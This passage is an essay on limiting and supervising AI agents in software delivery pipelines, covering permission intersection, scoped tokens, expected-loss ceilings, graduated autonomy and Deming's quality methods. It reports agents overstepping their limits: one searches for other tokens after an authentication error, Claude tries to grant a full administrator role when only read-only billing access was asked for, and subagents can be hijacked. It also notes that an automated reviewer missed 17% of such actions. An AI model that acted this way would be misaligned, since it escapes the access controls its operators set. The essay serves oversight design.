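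Composite identity can also block legitimate work. GitLab's *Composite identity should work on projects where project members cannot be added* describes projects whose settings prevent the service account from joining. The agent starts, does nothing and eventually fails without an explanation. A developer in a hurry may then be tempted to give the agent her own token.

### The intersection rule

GitLab's token combines the permissions of the agent and the requester. A fuller rule adds the task and the environment, so that an action goes ahead only if all four permit it. In set notation, the agent's effective authority is

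*E* = *A* ∩ *P* ∩ *T* ∩ *V*

where ∩ keeps only the actions that the sets have in common. Suppose a developer asks the shop's agent to repair last night's failed staging release while another team is running a load test in staging.

- *A*, the agent's role: read logs, push to a branch, deploy to staging, deploy to production, roll back production
- *P*, the developer's role: read logs, push to a branch, merge, deploy to staging, roll back production
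- *T*, the task: read logs, push to a branch, deploy to staging
- *V*, the environment during the load test: read logs, push to a branch, merge, deploy to production, roll back production

The agent cannot merge, and the developer cannot deploy to production, so *A* ∩ *P* leaves reading logs, pushing to a branch, deploying to staging and rolling back production. The task rules out the rollback and the load test rules out deploying to staging, so the agent can only read logs and push a fix to a branch. When the load test ends, the agent can deploy to staging without any change to its role. If an administrator with every permission had made the request, *P* would have excluded nothing, but the result would be the same because the task still excludes production.

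An agent that uses a person's credentials can do everything that person can do, unless some control restricts it to its task or environment.

The rule suits work that an agent does on somebody's behalf. It would have protected Tymshare's billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics, because users had no right to write to the statistics file. An agent with duties of its own needs a separate, narrow permission for them. The pipeline's permissions also need to be calculated separately, since a push to a branch can start jobs that run with a different token.

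### Credentials for one task

The task's set is usually the hardest of the four to enforce, because somebody has to turn a request in ordinary language into a list of permitted actions. Bucci and Lu note that an agent works out its approach as it goes, so nobody can fully predict which permissions it will need.

If a team can predict which actions a task will need, it can give the agent a short-lived credential limited to that task. When a job starts, an issuing service checks which job it is and who requested it, then provides a token that permits only the listed actions. The token expires after, say, fifteen minutes, so a copy found in a log the next day is useless. GitLab similarly creates a one-time composite identity for each run, though its roles are broader than a single task.

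Expiring tokens give little protection against mistakes, because an agent can delete a database in seconds. Expiry also has little effect if the agent can keep renewing the token. The list of actions a token allows therefore matters more than its time limit. Bucci and Lu also want systems to check the agent's authority each time it acts, since someone may have revoked that authority after the session began.

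In one case from Anthropic's records, an agent searched for other tokens after an authentication error. The error may have come from an access control working as intended, but the agent treated it as an obstacle. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager, meaning that the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. Anthropic blocks such searches because the tokens may belong to a different task. Each token the agent finds can enlarge *A*, so limiting one credential offers little protection if a broader one is in a nearby settings file.

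When Claude tried to assign a full administrator's role after being asked for read-only billing access, it apparently needed no credential beyond the one it already had. If that credential could assign the role, then *A* and *P* both permitted the action and only the task excluded it. Anthropic says its automatic reviewer caught the mismatch between the request and the role. A credential that could assign only the billing role would have prevented the escalation without anything having to judge what the employee meant.

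Both descriptions are brief and come from the company that sells the reviewer, but Anthropic also reports the reviewer's failures. In an early test on 52 real overeager actions, the reviewer let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history.

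### Handing work to a subagent

An agent can also pass part of its work to a second agent, called a subagent. The first agent, called the orchestrator, writes the subagent's instructions, which take the place of a user's request. Anthropic points out that the task therefore looks fully authorised inside the subagent. Suppose the developer asks why builds have become slow. The orchestrator attributes the slowdown to old files and tells a subagent to delete the shared build cache. The subagent's session shows an explicit instruction to delete and a matching deletion, although the developer only asked a question.

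Claude Code therefore runs its reviewer when the orchestrator delegates the work, and can refuse the handoff while it is still recognisable as the orchestrator's own choice. The reviewer runs again when the results come back, in case the subagent was hijacked by something it read, though this check only adds a warning to the results. The reviewer also checks the subagent's risky actions as they happen, but by then it lacks the developer's original request.

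Permissions provide a firmer limit. If the subagent receives only the part of the orchestrator's authority that its smaller task requires, then *E*₂ = *E*₁ ∩ *T*₂, and no chain of handoffs can add an action that the first agent lacked. The subagent in the example would get read access to the build server but could not delete the cache. Bucci and Lu call this narrowing "attenuation". They warn that people may share credentials if a system cannot issue a permission narrower than the holder's own.

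The requester's identity has to pass along the chain too. GitLab's *[18.9] Fix composite identity support for dependency proxy access* describes two faults that together made a service refuse an agent's downloads. The service, which supplies software components to pipeline jobs, exchanged the composite token for a short-lived one that contained only the service account's ID, which lost the link to the person. It also checked whether the service account was a member of the whole group, although GitLab adds such accounts only to individual projects.

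## Matching authority to risk

A separate identity and a narrow token limit what an agent can do, but a team still has to decide where to set the limit. An agent's authority is proportionate if the company could accept the losses that the agent's mistakes are likely to cause. To judge this, the team needs to know exactly what each permitted action lets the agent do, how likely the action is to go wrong, what the company loses if it does, and how much of that loss anyone can undo in time. Willis's accepted error rate covers only the likelihood that an action goes wrong.

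A reversible change can still cause harm if nobody reverses it in time. Microsoft's *Set autonomy boundaries and human control points*, a guide for engineers, gives the example of a change to a production pipeline's shared settings. An engineer can reverse it in theory, but may have only seconds between noticing the error and feeling its effects.

### Expected loss in two cases

The chance of an error and its cost combine into an expected loss:

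expected loss = *p* × *U*

where *p* is the chance that the action goes wrong and *U* is the unrecovered loss, meaning whatever remains lost after people have undone what they can.

Suppose the online shop's agent asks for permission to restart a service in staging. The service is stateless, meaning it keeps no data of its own between requests, so a fresh copy can replace it within seconds. In one restart out of 20, the agent picks the wrong service or interrupts a colleague's test, which wastes $100 of the testers' time. The expected loss is 0.05 × $100 = $5 per restart. An engineer who stops work for three minutes to approve a restart costs perhaps $6. Even if the engineer caught every mistake, approval would cost more than it saved, so the agent should restart the service without it.

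The agent also asks to delete a column from the production database. The column holds customers' tax-exemption numbers. No current code in the agent's repository uses it, but a program in another repository reads it once a quarter. Suppose one deletion in a thousand is a mistake of this kind. Permanently losing the numbers would cost the shop $500,000, but engineers can rebuild most of them from last night's backup, which reduces the loss to $20,000. The expected loss is 0.001 × $20,000 = $20. A careful review costs about $50, so by the same reasoning the agent should delete columns without review.

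Few database administrators would accept that. The result depends almost entirely on the backup. If the backup is unreadable, the expected loss is $500, ten times the cost of the review.

### A ceiling for losses that nobody can undo

Even with reliable figures, expected loss is a poor guide to rare disasters. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $5 million has an expected loss of $5, the same as the staging restart. The shop can budget for restarts because their actual cost over a year will be close to the average. The $5 million risk will almost certainly cost nothing, but if the loss does occur, it may close the shop, leaving no later years over which to average it.

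Most agent failures seem to be benign, but some are catastrophic, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026). Other industries set separate limits for catastrophic failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

A company can similarly limit the loss that each action may risk. The shop might decide that no agent may risk an unrecovered loss of more than $10,000 without a person's approval, however unlikely the loss. The restart stays below that limit, but the deletion exceeds it even if the backup works. The people accountable for the loss should set the figure, because it depends on what the company could survive.

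A team can sometimes change the action to keep it under the ceiling. For example, the agent could rename the column in a test copy and leave the production database to an engineer, who renames the column there and deletes it some months later. If the quarterly program fails in the meantime, the engineer can restore the old name without losing data.

Teams also need to check what "recoverable" means. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever made the change must already be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. A backup meets only the first requirement. If the shop has already sent out invoices with the wrong tax, restoring the column does not recall them.

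Restoring the old state can also destroy newer work. In Waghmare and Sufi's small local experiments, restoring a saved copy brought back a file's original contents but erased later edits. Merging the two versions worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs but stopped when they overlapped. Similarly, if the shop restored its whole database to recover one column, it would lose every order placed since the backup.

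Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings of 536 agent tools by how far people can undo their effects. Sufi then reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. The reviewed ratings matched the draft for only 75 tools and were stricter for 67 of the other 73. A coauthor's review with AI help can't establish which ratings are right, but it suggests that a first classification can easily be too optimistic. Treating unknown calls as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi do by default, therefore seems sensible.

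### How errors add up

Even a low error rate per action can make an error likely over a day's work. If each action independently has a chance *p* of going wrong, the chance of at least one error in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 5% per action, 20 actions give about a 64% chance of at least one error, and 100 actions give more than 99%. To keep the chance of any error in 20 actions down to 5%, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 390 actions.

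*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested the assumption that steps fail independently by giving agents chains of dependent requests to software services. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the segments when given them one at a time. If failures were independent, it would have completed about 35% of chains of 20 segments, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring, which does not check every intermediate step. The rest may be because a model that handles the early segments of a task tends to handle the later ones too.

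One error can also make the next more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a coding agent using GPT-4, now an old model, eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its edits, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain some of the difference.

If 5% of actions go wrong, 20 actions contain one error on average, whether the errors are independent or clustered. When they cluster, more runs finish without an error, but the bad runs contain several. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, finds a similar split between runs that go well and runs that go badly wrong. So a team should limit the total loss an agent can cause in one run, as well as the loss from each action.

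The same problem arises across many agents. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated fifty purchasing agents, each with a limit of $50,000 per order, at a company that could tolerate $250,000 of unrecovered exposure. A sudden price rise prompted them all to buy at once. Every order passed its own check, yet the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, by an average factor of 2.4. With a thousand agents, exposure reached 48 times the tolerance.

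Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a shared budget as a remedy. Before each action, software outside the agents charges the budget for the loss likely to remain after recovery, and refuses the action if the total would be too high. If the software cannot identify an action, it charges the highest rate that could apply. In a simulation with assumed losses, no run with the budget exceeded the loss tolerance, but Mohammadi and Bindschaedler call setting realistic charges the central open problem.

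In a delivery pipeline, a security notice about a common library could similarly prompt agents in 200 repositories to release updates within an hour. A shared budget would limit the damage from a bad update, but it would delay good ones and leave known security holes open longer.

### How much evidence supports more authority

Many schemes let an agent earn authority through a clean record, and the length of that record sets an upper bound, at 95% confidence, on the agent's true failure rate. If that rate is *ε*, the agent's chance of completing *n* trials without failure is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. The bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications.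 The approximation is good above about 30 trials, and the table uses the exact formula.

| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of an error in 20 more actions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 70% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

The upper bound on an agent's failure rate is the highest rate that its record cannot rule out. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) uses this bound to criticise the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. The agent may be excellent, but ten trials are too few to distinguish it from one that fails a quarter of the time.

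At ten production releases a week, a team needs 30 weeks to collect 300 clean ones and nearly six years to collect 3,000. By then the team will probably have replaced the model several times. A clean record can therefore justify autonomy for frequent, low-risk actions, but hardly ever for rare and dangerous ones. Taneja and Weber reach a similar conclusion and never let a clean record unlock deployments, changes to pipeline configuration or destructive commands.

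The 3/*n* rule requires comparable trials and a stable failure rate. Deming used control charts to check for stability. A new model or prompt can change the rate suddenly, so earlier trials count only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one. The tasks must also be similar. Three hundred staging restarts provide almost no evidence about production rollbacks, and 300 restarts of one service provide less evidence than 300 spread over many.

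Hostile input makes the bound close to useless. The rule holds only if future cases resemble past ones, and an attacker looks for a case the record does not include. An agent that has correctly sorted 3,000 legitimate bug reports may still follow the instructions in the first malicious one.

A record of approved actions has another weakness, which Taneja and Weber acknowledge in their own system. While a person approves each action, the record shows how the agent and the reviewer perform together. Promotion removes the reviewer, and Taneja and Weber know of no way to work out from that record alone how often the agent would fail unsupervised.

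Their system also resets the count of approvals to zero after each rejection. For a 5% limit on the failure rate, it requires 59 clean approvals in a row, but an agent that fails in exactly 5% of its actions will eventually produce such a streak, after 392 approvals on average by their formula. Counting every trial since the last change of model or prompt, including the rejected ones, is safer. With 300 trials, one failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

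### Microsoft's ceilings and AWS's scores

Microsoft bases an agent's authority over an action on how easily people can reverse it, its blast radius (everything a wrong action can affect before someone contains it) and the regulatory context. The agent may act alone if the action is easy to reverse and has a small blast radius. If the action is hard to reverse and has a medium or large blast radius, the agent may only suggest it and a person carries it out. A person must approve any other action with a medium blast radius, and any action with a small blast radius that is hard to reverse.

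To account for regulation, a separate list identifies actions that always need approval, including production deployments, operations on passwords and keys, and changes to access roles. Microsoft expects teams to give an agent more authority as audit evidence accumulates. But it wants a person involved in actions that are hard to reverse and have more than a minor effect, no matter how well the team has tested the agent's instructions. The team also records each decision, the reasons for it, and a date for review.

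The classification has no entry for an action that is easy to reverse but affects everyone, such as the shop's production rollback. The approval list would cover it, because it includes any change an agent makes to production, but customers cannot pay while the agent waits for approval.

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* bases an agent's authority on its record. Software scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions, and the score determines the agent's tier. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score; safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each; and efficiency for 15%.

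| Tier | Score | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | Read and list |
| T2, supervised | 41–70 | Also write; a person approves high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify; people review anomalies |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | Everything; people check afterwards |

A database stores the agent's current tier and its history, and the software that enforces permissions looks up the tier at every tool call. Every new agent starts at T1, whatever its test results. To move up, it must keep its score at least five points above the next tier's lower limit for the whole window of 50 actions, so promotion to T3 requires a score of at least 76. An agent moves down at the limit, and the five-point gap prevents an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth. If the safety score falls below a fixed minimum, or the software detects an injected instruction,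 the agent moves down immediately, however good its other scores are. If operators reject 30% of an agent's proposals, its safety score cannot exceed 70.

Slow promotion and fast demotion make sense, because trusting a bad agent usually does more harm than supervising a good one for too long. But 50 actions are too few to justify full access, because even if none of them fails, the true failure rate could be 5.8%. AWS offers its weights and limits as a starting template and gives no evidence for them. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026), which simulates a comparable scheme, acknowledges that its weights and thresholds are design choices that were not calibrated empirically.

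A single score per agent also combines unlike tasks. An agent could reach T4 through hundreds of routine label changes and then have permission to delete customer records. In *Governance Models for Agentic Software Delivery*, Kagai (2026) suggests separate levels of autonomy for different tasks, because the same agent may be safe deciding what share of customers gets a new version first but dangerous changing the structure of a database. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes network-repair agents that are demoted by task in a similar way. An agent that fails too often with one category of incident loses authority for that category.

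AWS tests changes to an agent's prompt, configuration or tools before releasing them, and a single unauthorised tool call in a hostile test case blocks the release. The post does not describe lowering the authority tier of a version that passes, although most of the existing record comes from the previous version. A cautious team would lower the tier until the new version has its own record.

The two schemes work better together. A team can use Microsoft's criteria to limit an agent's authority over each kind of action, and a score for each task to decide how much of that authority the agent gets now. Deleting the column would then remain a person's job even if the agent scored 100.

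### If nobody knows the probabilities

A critic could object that these calculations rely on guesses. The one-in-a-thousand chance of a wrong deletion is one, as is any figure for an action the agent has never taken, and multiplying guesses together can make the result look more reliable than it is.

This is often true, but many decisions do not need an exact probability. A $50 review of each deletion pays for itself if it prevents a $20,000 loss more than once in 400 deletions. To show that the agent fails less often than that, the shop would need about 1,200 deletions without a failure. At one column deletion a month, that would take a century, so the shop should keep the review. A wrong estimate matters little for the staging restart. If the agent makes a mistake in 8% of restarts instead of 5%, the shop loses only $2 per restart by skipping the approval.

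Setting the ceiling requires an estimate of the worst loss, but no probabilities. A team can usually make this estimate from a list of what the agent's credentials can reach. The list helps less with a loss of customers' trust, so the estimate will still be partly a judgement.

A team can also be too cautious. If it treats the 95% upper bound as the likely failure rate, it will overstate the risk and may require human approval for trivial actions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics article, warns against using such bounds in decisions and recommends using all available information. For an agent, that could include the supplier's tests and the team's experience with similar agents.

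A team with little of this information should start with small permissions. Six cyber security agencies from five countries give this advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which recommends beginning with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and prioritizing reversibility over efficiency (quoted in ASIS International's *Agentic AI Safety Guidance*).

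### Authority that grows in small steps

A team can judge every request sensibly and still give an agent more authority than it meant to. Barnes and colleagues describe an agent that at first only writes patches and later gains permission to change workflow files or deployment thresholds. Each new permission is reasonable on its own, but together they may move control of releases from people to the agent. Barnes and colleagues present this as an open question and do not report a case of it.

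The agent at the online shop could gain broad authority within a year, one permission at a time. It begins by repairing failed tests, and an engineer reviews every repair. After 300 good repairs, the team lets it merge its repairs without review. False alarms keep causing rollbacks, so the team lets it adjust the error rate that triggers one. Later the release manager goes on holiday, and the agent gets permission to release any version that passes the tests. It can now change the tests, decide whether a release has failed, and release new code to customers.

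Judging each permission separately understates the risk because each estimate assumes that the other checks remain in place. Letting an agent merge its own repairs seems low-risk while a release manager looks at every version. Once the agent can release versions too, a bad repair can reach customers without anyone seeing it, which raises the expected loss from the earlier permission. A team therefore has to recalculate the risk of the agent's existing permissions whenever it adds a new one or removes a check.

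Individual users give agents more freedom over time. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it work without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic also reports that interventions among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so the extra trust may have been at least partly justified. But individual habits cannot show whether a company would notice the same drift in its release process.

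A company can at least make the drift visible. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) proposes a separate autonomy level for each of an agent's skills, stored in a versioned file that agents cannot edit, so anyone can look up every change from the past year. The person responsible for releases could also review the full list of permissions, perhaps twice a year, and remove any that the company would not grant to a new agent today.

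## What Deming's principles say about supervising agents

Once an agent has its permissions, its supervisors have to decide how to respond to its mistakes. They can rewrite its instructions, review more of its work, withdraw some of its authority or change nothing. W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who influenced much of Willis's thinking, studied the same decision in factories and offices, mainly in *Out of the Crisis* (1982) and *The New Economics* (1993).

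Deming wrote nothing about AI agents, so applying his control chart, funnel experiment and inspection rule to agents in a delivery pipeline is mostly an inference from his work. In the Pop Goes the Stack interview, Willis connects Deming to agents only in general terms, saying that a hundred years of work on how organisations behave still applies. In his book on Deming, Willis (2024) applies the fourteen points for managers to software and security, but not to agents. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, draw on organisation science more broadly and describe their own accounts as preliminary.

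### The four parts of profound knowledge

Deming called the knowledge that managers need a "system of profound knowledge". In *The Deming System of Profound Knowledge*, an excerpt from *The New Economics*, he divided it into appreciation for a system, knowledge about variation, theory of knowledge, and psychology.

Appreciation for a system means understanding how the parts of an organisation affect each other. Deming held that people's performance depends largely on the system they work in. *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (Deming, 1975) describes a shoe manufacturer whose operators lost a lot of time rethreading their sewing machines. The owner blamed inexperience and carelessness, but every machine and every operator had the same trouble, which pointed to a shared cause. A few tests traced it to the cheap thread the owner had bought.

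An agent's system includes its model, prompt, tools, tests and the documents it reads. If all the online shop's agents fail on changes to the payment service, the most likely cause is something they share, such as an out-of-date description of that service. This is an inference from Deming, but *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) supports it. The paper reports that most agent systems enter production only partly integrated, and that defects in how the parts fit together cause more failures than errors in individual tasks do.

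Knowledge about variation lets a manager tell ordinary ups and downs from a change that has a specific cause. Willis applies this to security incidents. Companies usually rank incidents by severity and put most of their effort into the most severe, but he thinks Deming would look for patterns across all of them.

Theory of knowledge concerns how managers learn from experience. Deming treated management as prediction, and a prediction needs a theory that results can contradict. An agent's clean record, for example, supports predictions only about similar work.

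Psychology covers how people respond to the way others manage them. It still matters when agents do the work, because the engineers who report an agent's failures may fear for their jobs.

### A control chart for 400 changes a week

A common cause of variation belongs to the system and affects everything it produces. A special cause is specific to something identifiable, such as one machine or one worker. According to Deming, supervisors can make the mistake of adjusting a process that they should leave alone, or of leaving alone a process that needs adjusting. The control chart, which Walter Shewhart devised in the 1920s, gives them a rule that limits the combined loss from both mistakes.

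Suppose the shop's agents make 400 changes a week, and over several months an average of 3% fail, or 12 a week. Even if nothing about the agents changes, the count will differ from week to week by chance. The chart draws limits three standard deviations either side of the average:

limits = *p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the average failure rate and *n* is the number of changes. Here the standard deviation is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 400), or about 0.85 percentage points, so the limits are about 0.4% and 5.6%. That corresponds to between 2 and 22 failures.

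A week with 18 failures is within the limits, even though it is 50% above the average. A stable process with this average will have 18 or more failures in about three weeks a year. An engineer who looks for what went wrong that week will probably find an explanation, because one can be found for any 18 failures, but it is unlikely to be useful.

A week with 25 failures is above the upper limit. Chance alone would produce a count above that limit in roughly one week in 400, so the team should look for a particular cause, such as a new library version or an expired token. A week with no failures or only one is below the lower limit. The agents may have done something worth copying, or the software that records failures may have stopped working.

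The 18 failures still matter, even though they are common-cause variation. Deming agreed with textbooks that workers should leave such variation to chance, but he thought managers must not, because only they can change the system that produces it. If the shop cannot accept an average of 12 failures a week, it needs better tests, clearer task descriptions or a different model. Removing the cause of a 25-failure week only returns the shop to that average.

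Deming also insisted that control limits are not targets. The team calculates them from the agents' results, whereas the error rate that Willis wants companies to accept comes from a judgement about risk. If a company accepts 5%, an agent that averages 3% will still exceed that rate by chance in about one week in 100, when it has more than 20 failures. Deming's paper *Statistical Control of Quality in Japan* (1969) warns that a goal beyond what the process can achieve demoralises the people who have to meet it.

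The chart has weaknesses that matter more for agents than for factory parts. It reacts slowly to small changes. If the true failure rate rose from 3% to 4%, a weekly count would take about four months on average to cross the upper limit. The formula also assumes that failures are independent, so if one bad library breaks fifteen changes at once, the count will vary more than the formula predicts.

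A single average can also hide a change in the work. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* describes an audit agent that handles a simple bank reconciliation in one session and a complex analysis of many documents in the next. Suppose the shop's 400 changes include 300 easy ones with a 1% failure rate and 100 hard ones with a 9% rate, for an average of 12 failures. If the mix reverses, the average will rise to 28 and the chart will signal, although the agents are no worse at either kind of work. The team therefore needs a separate chart for each kind.

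### The funnel experiment and the agent's prompt

Deming used a funnel to show the harm of adjusting a stable process. A person drops marbles through the funnel towards a target. The marbles scatter around it, so the person moves the funnel to try to improve the results. Quality America's *Tampering Effects and Diagnosis* quotes the four rules from *Out of the Crisis*. In the table, σ² is the variance of the marbles when nobody moves the funnel.

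| Rule | After each drop, the person | Variance of the results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves the funnel over the target | σ² |
| 2 | Moves the funnel from where it is, by the size of the last error, in the opposite direction | 2σ² |
| 3 | Moves the funnel to the point opposite the last error, measured from the target | Grows with every drop; *k*σ² at drop *k* |
| 4 | Moves the funnel to where the last marble stopped | Grows with every drop; *k*σ² at drop *k* |

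Rule 2 looks sensible but makes the results more variable. If a marble stops 3 cm to the right of the target, the person moves the funnel 3 cm to the left. But the error came from chance, so it doesn't predict the next one. A marble that would have landed 2 cm to the left now lands 5 cm to the left. Each result combines its own chance error with the correction for the previous one, so the variance doubles and a typical miss grows by about 41%. Deming called such adjustments tampering. The Deming Institute lists everyday examples, such as changing a company's policy in response to the latest employee survey.

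Some edits to an agent's prompt follow the same pattern. On Monday the shop's agent rolls back a healthy release, and an engineer adds an instruction to be less hasty. On Thursday it waits too long to roll back a faulty release, and she tells it to act sooner. If both errors came from chance variation around a reasonable setting, each edit moves the agent away from that setting. As under Rule 4, an agent that starts each session from a summary it wrote of its working methods after the previous one can move a little further from its original instructions every time.

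Other edits correct a fault that will recur until someone fixes it. If the prompt names a package registry that the company has closed, the agent will keep failing, so there is no reason to wait for more data before correcting the prompt. Deming's funnel experiment is a poor model of this case because the error is not random.

A team can often tell a fault from a chance failure by repeating the agent's task under nearly the same conditions. If the agent fails 14 of 20 reruns, the prompt, the tools or the model has a fault that affects this task. If it succeeds in all 20, chance is the better explanation, and the engineer should repair the damage but leave the prompt alone. She needs to do the reruns before editing anything, because if the failure was a 3% accident, the agent will pass its next run 97% of the time whatever she changes, and almost any edit will seem to work.

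Andrikopoulos (2026) argues in *Tuning the Stochastic Machine* that a correction made only in conversation is lost when the session ends, and the same kind of error then returns in a colleague's session. He recommends fixing the immediate fault first, then naming the class of error and writing a dated rule with its reason. A rule should be general enough to prevent at least two different future errors, so one-off mistakes don't get one.

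This is close to Deming's thinking, because a recurring class of error is a fault in the system, and a lasting instruction changes the system. Andrikopoulos also warns that rules compete for the model's attention, so a team should remove those that no longer help. To find them, he suggests giving the agent tasks that usually provoke the error, with and without the rule. Counting how often each rule comes into play works badly, because a rule that works perfectly prevents the error and leaves no trace. His evidence is three cases from his own practice, which he says cannot establish how large the effect is.

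The funnel result also depends on the process being stable. *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment* (Macgregor, 1990) points out that continuous process industries have used active control with excellent results for decades. If a process drifts, the last error helps predict the next one, and correcting for it helps. An agent's surroundings drift as suppliers update libraries and colleagues reorganise the code, so some regular correction is sensible.

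According to *Deming's Funnel Problem*, the best procedure is to leave the funnel alone for a batch of drops, then correct it once by the average error. A correction based on *n* drops gives later results a variance of σ²(1 + 1/*n*). Correcting after one drop, which is rule 2, therefore doubles the variance, while correcting after 25 adds only 4%. Prompts have no such formula, but the same reasoning supports reading a month of failures together and editing the prompt to address the patterns in them.

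### When to inspect everything

Deming's third point for managers was to stop depending on inspection to achieve quality. Inspection finds bad items after the company has paid to make them, and it doesn't improve the process. Willis applies this to software. He writes that before continuous delivery, most companies had testers look for faults after the developers had finished, and that DevOps shifted attention to the process that produces the code. Requiring a person to review every change an agent makes partly returns to the older method.

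Deming's *Out of the Crisis* gives an all-or-none rule for inspection, which SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains. He did not recommend ending all inspection at once. Inspecting an item costs *k*₁. Leaving it uninspected costs *p* × *k*₂ on average, where *p* is the defect rate and *k*₂ is the cost of a defect that gets through. So a company should inspect everything if *p* is greater than *k*₁/*k*₂ and nothing if it is smaller. Inspecting half the items never gives the lowest cost, because the items can't be told apart beforehand. If inspecting one saves money on average, inspecting them all does too.

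In one of Deming's examples, a manufacturer spent $0.30 testing each circuit for its television sets. Repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing would pay only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. The actual rate was 0.015%, and with 60 circuits in each set, the company wasted almost $18 per television. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25 and paid $500 to correct a mistake later. One transaction in a thousand contained a mistake, which was twice the break-even rate, so the store should have checked them all.

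Suppose reviewing an agent's change costs the shop $20 and a faulty change that gets through costs $1,000. Reviewing every change then saves money if more than 2% are faulty. At the agents' 3% failure rate, reviewing all 400 changes costs $8,000 a week, while reviewing none costs $12,000 in failures, so the shop should review them all. If it then improves its tests and task descriptions until only 1% fail, the failures cost $4,000 a week without review, half the cost of reviewing them all. Deming's advice to stop depending on inspection therefore applies only after someone has improved the process.

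The rule needs several assumptions, and agents strain most of them:

- **One kind of item.** The rule treats every item alike. A correction to a help page and a change to the payment code have different failure rates and costs, so a team has to apply the rule to each kind of change separately.
- **A final test that finds the defect.** Deming assumed that a defective part makes the finished product fail before it leaves the company. A security hole can pass every test and reach customers.
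- **Perfect inspection.** If reviewers catch only a share *c* of the faults, the break-even rate rises to *k*₁/(*c* × *k*₂). With reviewers who catch 60%, it is 3.3%, and the shop would lose money by reviewing at its present 3%.
- **A stable process.** The defect rate has to come from a process in statistical control. SPC for Excel adds that a company that stops inspecting must still check enough items to know that this remains true.

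*k*₂ is also hard to estimate. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts Deming's logic but notes that most of the cost of an accepted defect is damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. Since the rule compares averages, it also has the weakness of expected loss and needs a separate ceiling for losses the company could not survive.

According to Baudin (2012), Deming made exceptions for processes that nobody knew how to build quality into, such as the manufacture of integrated circuits, and acknowledged that these still needed inspection. Even the best car makers test every engine before assembly. Language models may belong with these exceptions for now, because a company that buys a model has little control over how the model generates its output.

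The all-or-none rule easily justifies running automated tests on every change. If a test run costs two cents and a fault costs $1,000, testing saves money at any failure rate above 0.002%. A team can therefore keep running them on every change and apply the rule to reviewers' time.

### Definitions and experiments

None of these calculations works until the shop has defined what counts as a failed change. Deming wanted an operational definition, meaning a test that different people can apply and get the same result. According to the Deming Institute, he often said that a new rule for counting gives a new number.

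The shop might count a change as failed if someone rolls it back within a day, and find 12 failures among 400 changes. If it also counts changes that someone has to correct within a week, it might find 26. Plotting 26 failures on a chart that uses the narrower definition would start a search for a special cause, when only the definition had changed. A usable definition of failure for an agent states which event counts, how long after the change the team looks for it, and who decides in doubtful cases.

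Plan-Do-Study-Act is Deming's cycle for learning from a change to a process. The team plans a change and predicts its result. It then makes the change on a small scale, compares the result with the prediction, and adopts the change, drops it or tries another version. Willis describes how the security specialist Shannon Lietz in effect used the cycle on attackers. She studied what they targeted and how long they tried before giving up, and used the results to anticipate them.

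Suppose the shop predicts that giving its agents a current list of approved libraries will cut the failure rate from 3% to 2%. It gives the agents the list for half the changes, chosen at random. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the shop needs about 3,800 changes with the list and 3,800 without, which takes 19 weeks. Detecting an improvement from 3% to 1% would take less than four weeks.

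Most teams will not wait 19 weeks to test one edit. They can instead run both versions overnight on a stored set of old tasks, though these may not resemble the new ones. They can also accept not knowing whether a small edit helped. Even then, writing down the prediction is useful because it makes it harder to call whatever happens a success.

### Who answers for the failures

In 1975 Deming attributed about 85% of trouble to the system and 15% to special causes. He said the percentages only reflected his experience, so they cannot be used as an estimate for agents. His account of a trucking company is better evidence for the principle. At one terminal, 150 drivers made 617 recorded mistakes in a year, such as signing for ten cartons and collecting nine. Management sent the same warning letter for every mistake, whether it was the driver's first or fifteenth.

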